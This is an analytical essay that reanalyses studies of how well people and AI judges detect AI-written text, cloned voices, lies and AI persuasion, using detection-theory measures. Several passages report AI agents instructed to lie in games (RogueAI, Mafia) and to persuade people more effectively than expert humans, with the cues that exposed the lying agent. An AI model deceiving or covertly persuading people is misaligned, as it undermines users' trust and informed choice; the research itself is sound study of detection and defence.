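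GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, whether it was asked to find the AI's answer or the human's. Its own answers were usually longer than people's, so this helped it in the first task and hurt it in the second. If Zhao and colleagues had used only one of the two tasks, they would have concluded either that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing or that it systematically mistook its writing for a person's.

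GPT-4 also favoured the first position. When it had to identify the AI, it chose the first answer in about three-quarters or more of its judgments. It was right more than 90% of the time when the AI's answer came first, but no more than 40% when the AI's answer came second. GPT-5 had little or no preference for either position.

### What the text contained and what people used

To measure encoding, Zhao and colleagues scored every answer on twelve features, including length, typing errors, punctuation, repetition and vocabulary. They then fitted a statistical model that used the differences in these features to predict which answer in a pair was human. It classified 98.3% of the GPT-4 pairs and 92.5% of the GPT-5 pairs correctly. GPT-5's writing was closer to people's than GPT-4's was, but still easy to distinguish using these features.

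An accuracy of 92.5% on pairs requires a total variation distance of at least 0.61, so the best possible judge of single answers would be right at least 81% of the time. The 92.5% may be slightly too high, because a model with twelve features can partly fit chance patterns in 120 pairs. The methods describe using cross-validation (testing a model on cases left out of the fitting) to choose one of the model's settings, but not to calculate this score. GPT-5's own judgments avoid this problem because it made them without labelled examples. Its accuracy of about 90% requires a distance of at least 0.55, so the difference was real whatever the statistical model's exact score.

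People therefore had difficulty identifying GPT-5 mostly because they missed differences that were there. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and judges correctly took length as a sign of AI. GPT-5's answers were no longer than people's, but had denser punctuation and fewer typing errors. Many judges still relied on length and made little use of punctuation and typing errors. Those who used chatbots at least a few times a week relied more on these two signs and were better at finding the AI, which suggests that people can learn from experience which signs to look for. The two series also used different human answers and different judges, so some of the decline in detection may have other causes.

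Judges' explanations are a poor substitute for this kind of analysis, at least when the judge is an AI system. GPT-5 usually named features that predicted its choices, but it was often wrong about their direction. For example, it described greater detail as a sign of AI, although it was more likely to choose the more detailed answer as the human one. People's explanations matched their choices better.

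### Reading a conversation that someone else had

In a conversation, the judge's questions affect how much information there is to judge from. Someone who reads the transcript afterwards sees the same words but cannot ask further questions, and usually cannot see how long each reply took.

Readers in the 2024 experiment by Rathi and colleagues were right 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the original interrogators. But the two groups came from different populations, and the gap could have come from that difference. So for *Judging the Judges*, Rathi and colleagues recruited both groups from the same student population at the same time. They also gave the 616 transcripts to GPT-4o, the model behind most of the AI witnesses.

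| Judge | People called human | AI witnesses called human | d' | c | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogators | 71% | 40% | 0.81 | −0.15 | 64% |
| Readers | 73% | 47% | 0.69 | −0.27 | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 75% | 0.73 | −1.04 | 49% |

Readers were only slightly worse than interrogators, and the difference was not statistically significant. So most of the gap in the earlier experiment probably came from the difference in populations. Readers also agreed with the original verdict more often when they came from the same population as the interrogator (68% versus 55%), perhaps because people with similar backgrounds look for similar signs.

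GPT-4o's d' is about the same as the readers', so the converted figures do not support Rathi and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4o is less sensitive than people to the distinction between humans and machines. Its accuracy is lower because it answered "human" 81% of the time, although 64% of the witnesses were machines. An unbiased judge with the same d' would have been right about 64% of the time if half of the witnesses had been human. The estimate depends on human and AI transcripts varying equally, an assumption that matters more when the criterion is this extreme. GPT-4o was not especially good at recognising its own output, since it called its most convincing persona human 95% of the time.

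*Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues) found a much larger difference between reading conversations and questioning the participants. In the main experiment, judges read conversations on set topics, such as films or sports, in which neither party was trying to find out whether the other was human. Judges called people human 66% of the time and AI systems human 53% of the time. In a separate live test, judges questioned a person and GPT-3.5 and correctly told them apart every time, even when the person tried to imitate a machine.

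Some of that success came from faults in the disguise, such as differences in typing speed and refusals that began by saying the writer was an AI. Judges were no longer perfect against Meta's Llama 3 with its safeguards disabled. But the live judges could also choose questions that would expose a machine, as interrogators did in Jones and Bergen's experiments by typing random letters. Rathi and colleagues' readers could at least see an interrogator's questions and the replies. Readers of a friendly chat about films have much less evidence, so we can infer little from their failure about how the same AI would perform under questioning.

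### Trained classifiers on six tasks

The friendly chats were part of a six-task benchmark, for which Zhang and colleagues collected 72,191 judgments, mostly from 1,916 people. Judges saw one item at a time. For comparison, the researchers trained simple classifiers on labelled examples to separate human from AI responses. The table shows the converted results, averaged over the AI systems in each task.

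| Task | People's responses called human | AI responses called human | d', human judges | d', trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing an image | 67% | 54% | 0.34 | 1.54 |
| Word association | 58% | 53% | 0.13 | higher |
| Conversation | 66% | 53% | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| Naming the main colour | 55% | 39% | 0.40 | lower |
| Listing objects in an image | 53% | 37% | 0.41 | 1.86 |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 0.33 | 1.65 |

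In five of the six tasks, the responses contained far more information about whether they came from a person or an AI than people used. The classifier for conversations picked up more of this information than people did, although it judged single sentences and they read whole conversations. When Blenderbot, a chatbot from Meta, talked to another AI, people called it human 67% of the time, slightly more often than they did the participants in conversations between two people (64%), but the classifier recognised it more easily than any other language model.

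The classifiers had trained on far more examples than the human judges. Zhang and colleagues also gave the judges brief training with feedback, which did not significantly improve their performance, and retrained the classifiers on equally few examples. People then did better than the classifiers on image descriptions and colours, about as well on conversations, and still worse on the other three tasks. Even a large difference can take many examples to learn, so people's failure to detect one after a few dozen items does not mean that the responses are alike.

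Classifiers also did worse on AI systems that weren't in their training data. In the conversation task, they did slightly worse than human judges on these systems. A classifier that fails on an unfamiliar system may have learned only patterns specific to the systems it was trained on. The 33 AI experts Zhang and colleagues tested were better than other people at recognising AI responses and about equally good at recognising human ones, so their sensitivity was higher.

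### AI judges of recorded speech

In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested judges on recorded dialogues between a person and either another person or one of nine AI systems that listen and reply in speech. Other dialogues were scripts read entirely by synthetic voices. People judged the recordings correctly 73% of the time, while nine general-purpose AI models averaged 45%.

Those figures are hard to interpret because about two-thirds of the test dialogues came from machines. A judge that always answered "machine" would have scored 67%, more than any of the nine models and only six points less than people. The next table gives d' and c for the dialogues with the speech systems, excluding the scripted ones, alongside the published overall accuracy.

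| Judge | People called human | Speech systems called human | d' | c | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 16% | 1.51 | 0.22 | 73% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 96% | 73% | 1.20 | −1.21 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 27% | 0.81 | 0.21 | 63% |
| SeaLLMs-Audio | 11% | 15% | −0.19 | 1.12 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 78% | 76% | 0.06 | −0.75 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, trained for the task | 95% | 3% | 3.57 | 0.13 | 96% |

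SeaLLMs-Audio had no useful ability to tell people from machines but scored 57% because it usually answered "machine". GPT-4o-Audio scored 41% although it was fairly good at separating people from the speech systems. But it recognised only one of 144 scripted dialogues as synthetic, so a good d' against one kind of machine does not guarantee a good d' against another.

Qwen2.5-Omni was close to guessing until Li and colleagues trained it, first to predict human ratings of features such as rhythm, hesitation and emotion, and then to tell people from machines. The recordings were the same, so the difference was already in them and the model had missed it before training.

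The trained judge's 96% may partly reflect differences in recording conditions. The researchers took many of the human dialogues from existing collections but recorded the speech systems in a studio, so the judge could have learned to recognise the studio. They reduced this risk by equalising volume and pauses. The judge also did well on three outside collections, but each contained only human or only synthetic dialogues. Recording people and machines in the same room with the same equipment would be a better test.

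### Who has to fail before an AI is indistinguishable

To claim that students could not distinguish an AI system from people after five minutes of chat, researchers only need to test such students. Calling the system "indistinguishable" without naming a judge is a claim about the total variation distance between its conversations and people's, which limits how well any judge could tell them apart. To support that claim, researchers would need a panel of judges who are likely to fail for different reasons.

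The human judges should include people who have experience with the system under test and have received feedback on their mistakes in judging it, because judges without this preparation may rely on signs that only distinguished older models from humans. At least some judges should question the system themselves, with enough time and no restrictions on topic. Otherwise the test covers only answers to someone else's questions.

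The panel should also include a classifier trained on many labelled outputs from the same system with the same prompt, and tested on outputs it has not seen. General-purpose AI models are useful additions because they need no training, but they can make errors unrelated to the text. Researchers should show them each pair in both orders, ask them which text is human as well as which is AI, and report d' instead of accuracy. Some judges should receive many texts from the same source, since a small difference is visible only across a large sample.

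Even if every judge on the panel failed to find a difference, a better judge might find one later, so the claim that there is none would remain provisional. At least one judge detected each of the main systems discussed here. GPT-5 recognised its own answers to the Strange Stories, a trained judge recognised the speech systems, and GPTZero identified the persona models in the conversations that Hager and colleagues took from the three-party test.

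## Detecting lies, and whether warnings sharpen judgment or only raise suspicion

In a typical lie-detection experiment, volunteers tell truths and lies, and judges label each statement. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports covering 24,483 judges, who had no special training or equipment. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time. They correctly labeled 61% of the truths but only 48% of the lies, because they tended to believe people, a tendency known as truth bias.

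These figures can be converted by treating a true statement as the human item and a verdict of "true" as a verdict of "human". The hit rate is then the share of truths that judges believe (61%), the false-alarm rate is the share of lies they believe (52%), and a negative c means that judges lean towards belief. The averages give a c of −0.17. Bond and DePaulo report a mean d' of 0.24, so their judges were worse at telling lies from truths than judges in the 2024 two-party test were at telling GPT-4 from people, where d' was 0.34.

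In studies where judges caught more lies, they also tended to believe fewer truths (a correlation of −0.53). Bond and DePaulo conclude that the studies differed mainly in how suspicious the judges were, and much less in how well they could tell lies from truths. A study that reported only the share of lies caught would therefore have measured mostly the judges' suspicion.

### Accuracy depends on how many statements are lies

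Of the 384 groups of judges, 343 heard equal numbers of truths and lies. A judge's bias affects accuracy much more when most statements are true. The table compares three hypothetical judges, each with a d' of 0.24. The second is close to Bond and DePaulo's average.

| Judge | c | Truths believed | Lies caught | Accuracy with 50% lies | Accuracy with 10% lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | −0.80 | 82% | 25% | 53% | 76% |
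| Average | −0.17 | 61% | 48% | 55% | 60% |
| Suspicious | 0.40 | 39% | 70% | 54% | 42% |

When half of the statements are lies, the three scores are almost the same. When one in ten is a lie, they range from 42% to 76%, although the judges are equally good at telling truths from lies. Someone who believed everything would then score 90%. The formula for the best criterion puts c at about −9 for judges with so little ability, so in practice they should never call anything a lie, unless missing a lie is much worse than making a false accusation.

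The equal split also explains why accuracy and d' ranked Bond and DePaulo's studies almost identically (a correlation of 0.99), since bias had little effect on accuracy in that design. *The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments*, a preprint, shows how poor a substitute for d' accuracy can be with other proportions. Its AI judge classified more than three-quarters of the people interviewed about cheating as lying. With a realistic share of liars, the judge's accuracy fell to 15.9%.

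Truth bias describes how people answer when asked to judge honesty, but according to truth-default theory, they usually do not judge it at all. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, explains that people accept what they hear unless something triggers suspicion, and that a researcher's question about honesty is itself a trigger. In his favourite example, a research assistant poses as a fellow participant in an experiment. Real participants almost never suspect the assistant, so their accuracy is near zero instead of 54%.

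People who believe a message without considering whether it is a lie are not making a decision, so we can't calculate a meaningful criterion for them. An experiment that asks "true or false?" prompts them to decide, which removes one of the main reasons lies succeed. Levine considers believing by default sensible, since most communication is honest and many lies do little harm.

### What a fair comparison of human and AI liars needs

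In the imitation game, the machine lies about being human. To compare people and AI systems as liars about anything else, researchers need four kinds of statement on the same topics: truths and lies from people, and truths and lies from the AI. In a game, people and AI systems need to play the same honest and dishonest roles. Judges then label statements from both sources, and the researchers calculate d' and c for each source separately. Suppose they obtain these results:

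| Source | Truths believed | Lies believed | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 55% | 0.13 | −0.19 |
| AI | 75% | 65% | 0.29 | −0.53 |

Judges believe more of the AI's lies than of people's, but they are also better at telling the AI's lies from its truths. The AI's apparent advantage as a liar comes from sounding credible whatever it says. The share of lies believed matters most to the target of a fraud, who hears only lies. Someone who relies on the same AI for many answers, a few of them false, should care more about d', which measures how well judges tell lies from truths.

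Speakers' incentives need to match as well. Bond and DePaulo found that judges believed 57% of statements from speakers with no special incentive to be believed and 53% from speakers who had one. The judges distinguished lies from truths about equally well in both groups. An AI system told to be convincing could therefore look better or worse than human volunteers partly because the volunteers had a different incentive.

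A fair test also needs many speakers. Levine points out that some liars seem sincere to nearly everyone, while some awkward but honest people seem to be lying. A study with only a few speakers may by chance include mostly one type, and its d' could then be unusually high or even negative. Testing an AI with a single prompt carries a similar risk.

### Experiments with AI lies

An early experiment with GPT-3 came fairly close to this design. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Spitale and colleagues asked 697 people to judge true and false tweets, some by real Twitter users and some by GPT-3. Participants recognised 92% of the human-written false tweets and 89% of the AI-written ones. The AI's false tweets fooled people slightly more often, which could be because their falsehood was harder to detect or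 because the AI's tweets were more believable in general. Only comparing them with the true tweets from each source can separate these explanations. The Twitter users may also have believed what they wrote, in which case their false tweets were errors and not lies.

Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, used 243 true stories about people's lives and 262 invented ones, which GPT-4-Turbo reworded to appear truthful. Each participant rated ten stories, with the invented ones either in their original form or reworded. When the rewording was tailored to the kind of judge, both people and trained classifiers performed at chance in telling true stories from invented ones.

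This experiment has a baseline of human lies but none of AI-reworded truths. If rewording makes any story more believable, it will help liars only as long as honest people don't use it too. The instructions also differed. The model had to make the stories convincing, whereas the original writers only had to imagine an event and write about it as if it had happened. Asking people to make the same stories more convincing would show how much the model adds to what a motivated human editor could do.

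In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) compared human and AI liars in Mafia, a game in which two secret "mafia" players try to keep the others from identifying them. They ran 35 games in which GPT-4o played every role and took 28 human games from an existing collection. GPT-4-Turbo read each transcript and named two suspects.

| Result | AI games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| At least one mafia player named | 52% | 59% |
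| Expected from guessing | 38% | 40% |
| Both mafia players named | 8% | 13% |
| Expected from guessing | 2% | 3% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive more effectively than people do, but the evidence is weak. A gap between 52% and 59% would often arise by chance even if every transcript were a separate game (p ≈ 0.4), and many of the transcripts are the same game cut off after different days. The AI games also averaged about 29,500 words and the human games about 430, so GPT-4-Turbo had very different material to work with.

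The experiment also had no human judges. GPT-4-Turbo always had to name two players, so a general tendency to trust or suspect could not affect its score, but people might look for different signs. Models can judge honesty differently from people. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, people called 59–64% of statements true, depending on the instructions, while language models called 67–99% true.

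*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) used visitors to an Italian science festival as judges. Visitors could ask each of two GPT-4.1 agents up to four questions about a fictional incident, such as a stolen password, and then chose which agent to shut off. One agent was instructed to tell the truth and the other was allowed to lie. Both were instructed to persuade the visitor to shut off the other, so their incentives matched.

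They identified the deceptive agent in 235 of 415 sessions, or 56.6%. Because this was a forced choice, the result converts to a d' of 0.24, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.41. Bond and DePaulo's average for human liars is also 0.24, but this does not show that GPT-4.1 lies as well as people do, because few of the judges in the older studies could question the speaker and the lies were about other things. The festival game has no human liars, but adding them would be straightforward because a person could play either agent from the same instructions.

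The agents' answers contained evidence of which one was deceptive, but people failed to use it, as with GPT-5's answers to the Strange Stories. The deceptive agent answered with a question about three times as often as the truthful agent, and it hedged in 30% of its answers, compared with 17%. A simple classifier that used such features, along with the length of the answers, picked the right agent 75.6% of the time (d' = 0.98). Choosing the agent that used fewer words would have been right in 61% of sessions.

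In 65% of sessions, visitors asked both agents much the same questions, which made no clear difference to their accuracy. In 37%, they accused an agent directly. These visitors were right 51% of the time, compared with 60% for the others, a gap that could be due to chance. Candussio and colleagues suggest that an accusation gives the agent a chance to deny it convincingly, but visitors may also have accused an agent when they had no better idea.

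Studies with only AI players cannot show whether the signs of lying they find are unique to AI. For example, *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) analyses what language models wrote while playing Werewolf, a variant of Mafia, in Chinese. Human players might show the same signs when they lie.

### Warnings and suspicion

People may miss many lies because they are too trusting, so in 1990 Levine and Steve McCornack tested the effect of warning them. The warning reduced truth bias without eliminating it. Later work showed that suspicious judges catch more lies but reject more truths. When truths and lies are equally common, overall accuracy stays about the same, as it does for the trusting and suspicious judges in the table above.

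Some researchers think suspicion can make people worse at detecting lies. In two experiments by Stel and colleagues, participants who had been made distrustful judged honest people to be more deceitful than liars. Stel and colleagues suggested that distrust led participants to rely on false beliefs about how liars behave. Levine doubts this explanation because signs such as blinking and looking away barely distinguish liars from honest people, so relying on them should leave judges close to chance, not far below it. He thinks an unrepresentative set of speakers is a more likely cause.

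The same question arises for games that teach players to spot misinformation. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed research on these games in 2023 and found that players became more sceptical but no better at telling true from false. However, *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies as evidence that the games help people identify manipulative techniques.

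A study that tests players only on misinformation cannot settle the disagreement. Suppose that players believe 75% of true posts and 45% of false ones before a game, and 65% and 34% afterwards. A test using only false posts would show an improvement, but the players' ability to tell true posts from false ones (d') is 0.80 both times, and their tendency to reject posts (c) has risen from −0.27 to 0.01. If one post in ten is false, players will reject 11 more false posts and 90 more true ones per 1,000 posts. The game therefore leaves them worse off unless believing a false post is more than eight times as harmful as rejecting a true one.

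People can get better at telling lies from truths, but this seems to require better evidence or better use of it. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) considers whether people detect lies poorly because they rely on the wrong signs or because there are few good signs to find. Levine cites its finding that people tend to rely more on the more informative signs, which counts somewhat against the first explanation. But people can overlook a useful sign, at least in written statements. Kleinberg and colleagues describe experiments in which people who rated only how detailed a statement was separated truths from lies with 65–70% accuracy, compared with 50–52% for people who judged honesty directly.

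Technical aids can supply further evidence, but people do not always use it well. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants had an AI lie detector's predictions to help them judge twelve short statements about past experiences, but they wrongly rejected confident accusations from the detector.

### Twelve minutes of practice with cloned voices

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, tested whether labelled examples help people recognise AI voices. Thirty Mandarin speakers judged 297 recorded sentences. A third were human, a third were AI clones made from a short sample of the same speakers, and a third were more accurate clones trained on a longer recording. Participants then listened to about 12 minutes of stories labelled "human" or "AI", and judged another 297 recordings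 with new sentences.

With human speech as the signal, d' rose from 0.38 before the training to 0.54 afterwards, but the increase was not statistically significant. The criterion changed much more clearly, as participants went from leaning towards "human" to leaning towards "AI" (p < 0.001).

Yang and colleagues suggest that participants may have learned from the training that two-thirds of the voices were artificial. If so, their suspicion was reasonable in the second test. With a d' of 0.54 and one voice in three human, the criterion (c) that gives the most correct answers is about 1.3, a strong bias towards answering "AI". The same criterion would work poorly on phone calls, where most callers are presumably still human.

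The paper's full title states that training "does not improve behavioral discrimination", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the change in d' of about 0 to 0.31, so the training may have had no effect or nearly doubled sensitivity. Also, no group took both tests without training, so any improvement could have come from practice.

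Participants also wore caps that recorded their brain activity. After the training, their brain responses to the three kinds of voice differed at about 55, 210 and 455 milliseconds, but the researchers had found no significant differences beforehand. Yang and colleagues argue that listeners' brains had begun to register differences that did not yet influence their answers, and that learning the proportions alone would not have produced these brain responses. But listeners may have both become slightly more sensitive to the voices and, separately, learned to expect more AI.

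The voice training told participants which voices were artificial, but not what to listen for. Gray and colleagues' five-minute training on faces pointed out specific faults, and it did help. This difference may matter, although faults may simply be easier to learn in faces than in voices.

### Teaching people to resist an AI persuader

Fan and colleagues tested a defence against persuasion rather than against lies. Some of their 274 participants spent about 15 minutes on a tutorial in which they played a language model in training. They predicted words, imitated example answers and chose the responses people would prefer. The tutorial included examples of manipulation and of persuasive techniques such as emotional appeals. The control group watched a video about the history of AI.

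Each participant then talked to a ChatGPT-4o agent in one of three situations. The agent asked for a donation to a children's charity, asked for money without giving a good reason, or recommended hotels while promoting certain "featured" ones. Participants knew that no real money was involved.

| Request | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Charity donation | 75.9% | 69.2% |
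| Malicious request for money | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Featured hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three | 59.4% | 48.2% |

After adjustment for participants' backgrounds, the tutorial reduced their odds of being persuaded by 42% (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96). The reduction was not significant in any single situation, but the groups were small.

The tutorial did not clearly help people tell harmful from benign persuasion. Agreement dropped most for the hotel, which the researchers class as ethical persuasion. If we count agreeing to the donation or the hotel as a hit and paying the malicious agent as a false alarm, the hit rate fell from 69% after the video to 58% after the tutorial, and the false-alarm rate fell from 32% to 26%. Sensitivity (d') was therefore 0.94 after the video and 0.83 after the tutorial. The response criterion (c) rose from about 0 to 0.22, which suggests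 that participants became more reluctant to agree to any request.

This conversion is only a rough guide, because someone who declines to donate or prefers another hotel has not made a mistake, and the three requests differed in many ways besides honesty. Only 76 people faced the malicious agent, so the true change in d' could plausibly be anywhere from −0.8 to 0.6. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial seems to build a general resistance to persuasion, which could also weaken useful persuasion, such as encouragement to exercise.

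The paper reports some signs of better judgment. Among participants who agreed to pay, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity ($72 on average, versus $63) and less to the malicious agent ($43, versus $61). But only 11 people in each group paid the malicious agent, and both differences could easily be due to chance. Participants who had taken the tutorial also rated the hotel agent as more truthful and more persuasive, even though fewer of them chose the hotel it promoted.

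It is unclear how the tutorial worked. It raised participants' ratings of their own knowledge of AI, but those ratings did not predict who resisted persuasion. The tutorial may also have made people warier of persuasion by humans, which the study could not test because every persuader was an AI.

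## Persuasion experiments with human persuaders as the baseline

To compare an AI's persuasiveness with a person's, researchers need three randomly assigned groups. One talks to an AI that argues for a position, another talks to a person who argues for the same position, and the third has a neutral conversation about something else. If "change" means the change in a group's agreement with the position, the AI's lead is

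lead = (change after AI − change after neutral chat) − (change after person − change after neutral chat).

The neutral group cancels out of this formula, but researchers still need it to tell whether either persuader had any effect, and to support claims such as "twice as persuasive". Suppose agreement rises by six points among people who talk to an AI and by four among those who talk to a person. The AI's lead is two points regardless of how much agreement changes in the neutral group. But if agreement rises by two points in the neutral group, the AI's effect is four points and the person's is two, which makes the AI twice as persuasive rather than one and a half times.

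An open-minded audience raises the scores of both human and AI persuaders, much as a trusting judge calls both people and AI systems human more often. The human persuaders' scores also depend on who they are, what they are paid, how they prepare, and whether they type, speak or appear in a video.

### Five groups of human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) varied most of these conditions in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, published in June and later revised, which covers four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three experiments, participants rated a UK policy position, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether they were talking to a person or one of six AI models, and rated the position again. The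 neutral group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic.

| Persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top 10% | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, about £8 per conversation | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, same prizes, about £8.50 per conversation | 21 days' notice, 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
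| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, same prizes | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | £30 an hour, same prizes, about £10 per conversation | 16 hours' paid research and 7 hours' practice in total, plus coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI was more persuasive than every human group, but the size of its lead depended heavily on which group it was compared with. Random laypeople achieved a little over a third of the AI's effect, and elite debaters achieved almost two-thirds. If the study had recruited only laypeople, the AI would have looked nearly three times as persuasive as humans in general.

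In the tournament, 1,154 laypeople competed over four rounds, and roughly the top tenth were invited to the main experiment. These winners did 2.5 points better than the random laypeople. Some of that gap is presumably talent, but the winners had also practised, earned twice as much per hour, and received a bonus for each conversation based on how their effect compared with the AI's. Giving random laypeople the same pay, bonuses and practice would show how much of the gap came from talent.

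All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted for the ten positions they expected to argue most persuasively, and the other groups had to argue the same ones. This favoured the debaters, yet they did only about a point better than the tournament winners. The canvassers had typically held around 10,000 conversations and did no better than the winners. Competitive debaters speak in front of judges, and canvassers presumably do most of their work aloud, so experience of persuasion does not guarantee a strong baseline when the task is unfamiliar.

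The AI's lead also depends on which AI results the researchers use. The first four leads in the table compare each human group with the AI's average over three experiments, about 12.9 points. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the debaters only with the AI systems in the same experiment, the lead was 6.0 points instead of 4.6. The 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters also comes from a comparison within one experiment, so it should be compared with the 6.0-point lead to judge the effect of coaching.

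The lead was positive for all ten positions, ranging from 3.0 to 9.6 points. It was larger among participants who initially disagreed with the position. The lead was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 at the 75th, where participants had less room to increase their agreement.

### Could a better human have won?

An average can obscure a few exceptional persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments. The best individual, a coached debater, scored 9.9 points, four below the AI. Their statistical model pulls extreme scores towards the group average, which is sensible when each person has held only about 8 to 25 conversations but makes exceptional individuals harder to detect. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's at the 5% level, whereas about 16 would be expected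 by chance if everyone were exactly as persuasive as the AI.

The researchers calculate that a new recruit to any of these groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating the AI. They assume that persuasive ability is normally distributed within each group, which is hard to check at the extremes, where the most persuasive people would be.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, takes the result to show that the best AI systems out-persuade "the best humans we can find". Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, distinguishes the typical professional from the human peak, such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion. By that standard, the canvassers are a professional baseline. The debaters are at the peak of a different activity, and their small advantage over the tournament winners suggests that little of their skill carried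 over to typed chat with strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the AI's lead over human strangers may not hold against persuaders the audience already knows and trusts.

The AI also had a tested strategy, while the human groups had to rely on their own judgment. Researchers instructed it to concentrate on giving information, the strategy that had worked best in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a set of experiments with 76,977 participants. The debaters had about five practice conversations each before the first experiment, but no feedback on how persuasive they had been. The tournament winners learned only whether they had reached the next round. The imitation games had a similar imbalance, because researchers chose the best of many prompts but did not select the human witnesses in the same way.

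### Coaching the debaters with the AI that beat them

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how much each of their conversations had changed the participant's view. They could also pick any moment in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written in their place.

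After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. That was about 1.6 more claims, which implies a rise from roughly 3 to 4.6. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), so coaching may have had no effect on it. Even a 2.5-point rise would have closed less than half of the original 6.0-point gap.

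The AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, so imitating its strategy was easier than matching its output. The uncoached debaters averaged 95 seconds and 54 words per reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second.

### An AI held to human length and speed

The same experiment included an AI without this advantage. Its messages averaged about 51 words and arrived after about 92 seconds, to match the debaters before coaching. The models tended to miss the word limit, so the researchers adjusted the models' target length each day until the average was correct.

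The restricted AI and the coached debaters tied, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI beat the restricted one by 4.2 points (2.8 to 5.5), about the same as its lead over the coached debaters. The comparison between the two AI versions is the most informative in the paper because the models and the strategy stayed the same while the AI's rate of output changed.

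The restricted AI and the coached debaters were not exactly matched. Coaching had lengthened the debaters' messages to about 61 words, ten more than the AI's. The restriction also applied to each message, not to the whole conversation, which could last from two to ten turns, so the total text could still differ. Because the researchers shortened and delayed the AI's messages at the same time, we can't tell which change mattered more. Testing long messages with the delay and short messages without it would separate the two effects.

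The AI's greater output seems to account for about half of its lead over random laypeople and nearly all of its lead over the best-prepared debaters. If restricting the AI to human writing speed reduces its lead by 4.2 points, it would still be about four points ahead of the laypeople. This is a rough estimate because the two groups took part in different experiments.

Hackenburg and colleagues think output matters because it lets the AI present more facts. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of factual claims per conversation closely predicted persuasiveness (R² = 0.89). When the researchers restricted the AI, its claims fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well it had understood them fell by about 7.

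But the number of claims can't be the full explanation. The restricted AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the coached debaters fewer than 5, yet they were equally persuasive. Either the debaters' claims were more effective or they did something else well. The correlation also comes from only a few group averages, and groups that made more claims differed in other ways too.

### Is speed an unfair advantage?

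The answer depends on the purpose of the comparison. If we want to know whether an AI argues better than an expert, its typing speed should not count, just as it would not count in a comparison of two essayists. The restricted AI is then the right competitor. It was about as persuasive as coached elite debaters, which is remarkable for an AI but is not evidence of superhuman skill in argument.

For a campaign manager deciding whether to replace human staff with chatbots, the relevant figure is instead the unrestricted AI's lead of roughly four to six points over the expert groups, because voters would talk to the AI at its normal speed. Neither figure includes another advantage of AI: one system can hold thousands of conversations at once.

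The second reading also requires that the human staff work as they normally would, which they could not do here. The platform blocked copying and pasting to stop people from using AI-generated text, and persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. The debaters had spent eight hours on research but had to compose every message from scratch. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this may have slowed people compared with settings where they can paste prepared answers. A team with a library of well-researched paragraphs could send several hundred words in a few seconds. Testing such a team would show how much of the AI's lead a human campaign could recover without using AI.

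If the amount of text the AI produces explains most of its lead over experts, the lead should also shrink in spoken conversation. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, while the debaters produced about 34 words a minute in text, including time spent reading and thinking. An AI speaking aloud at that conversational pace would need about two minutes to say the 294 words it can send instantly as text. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) accordingly limits its claim about outperforming experts to "short text conversations".

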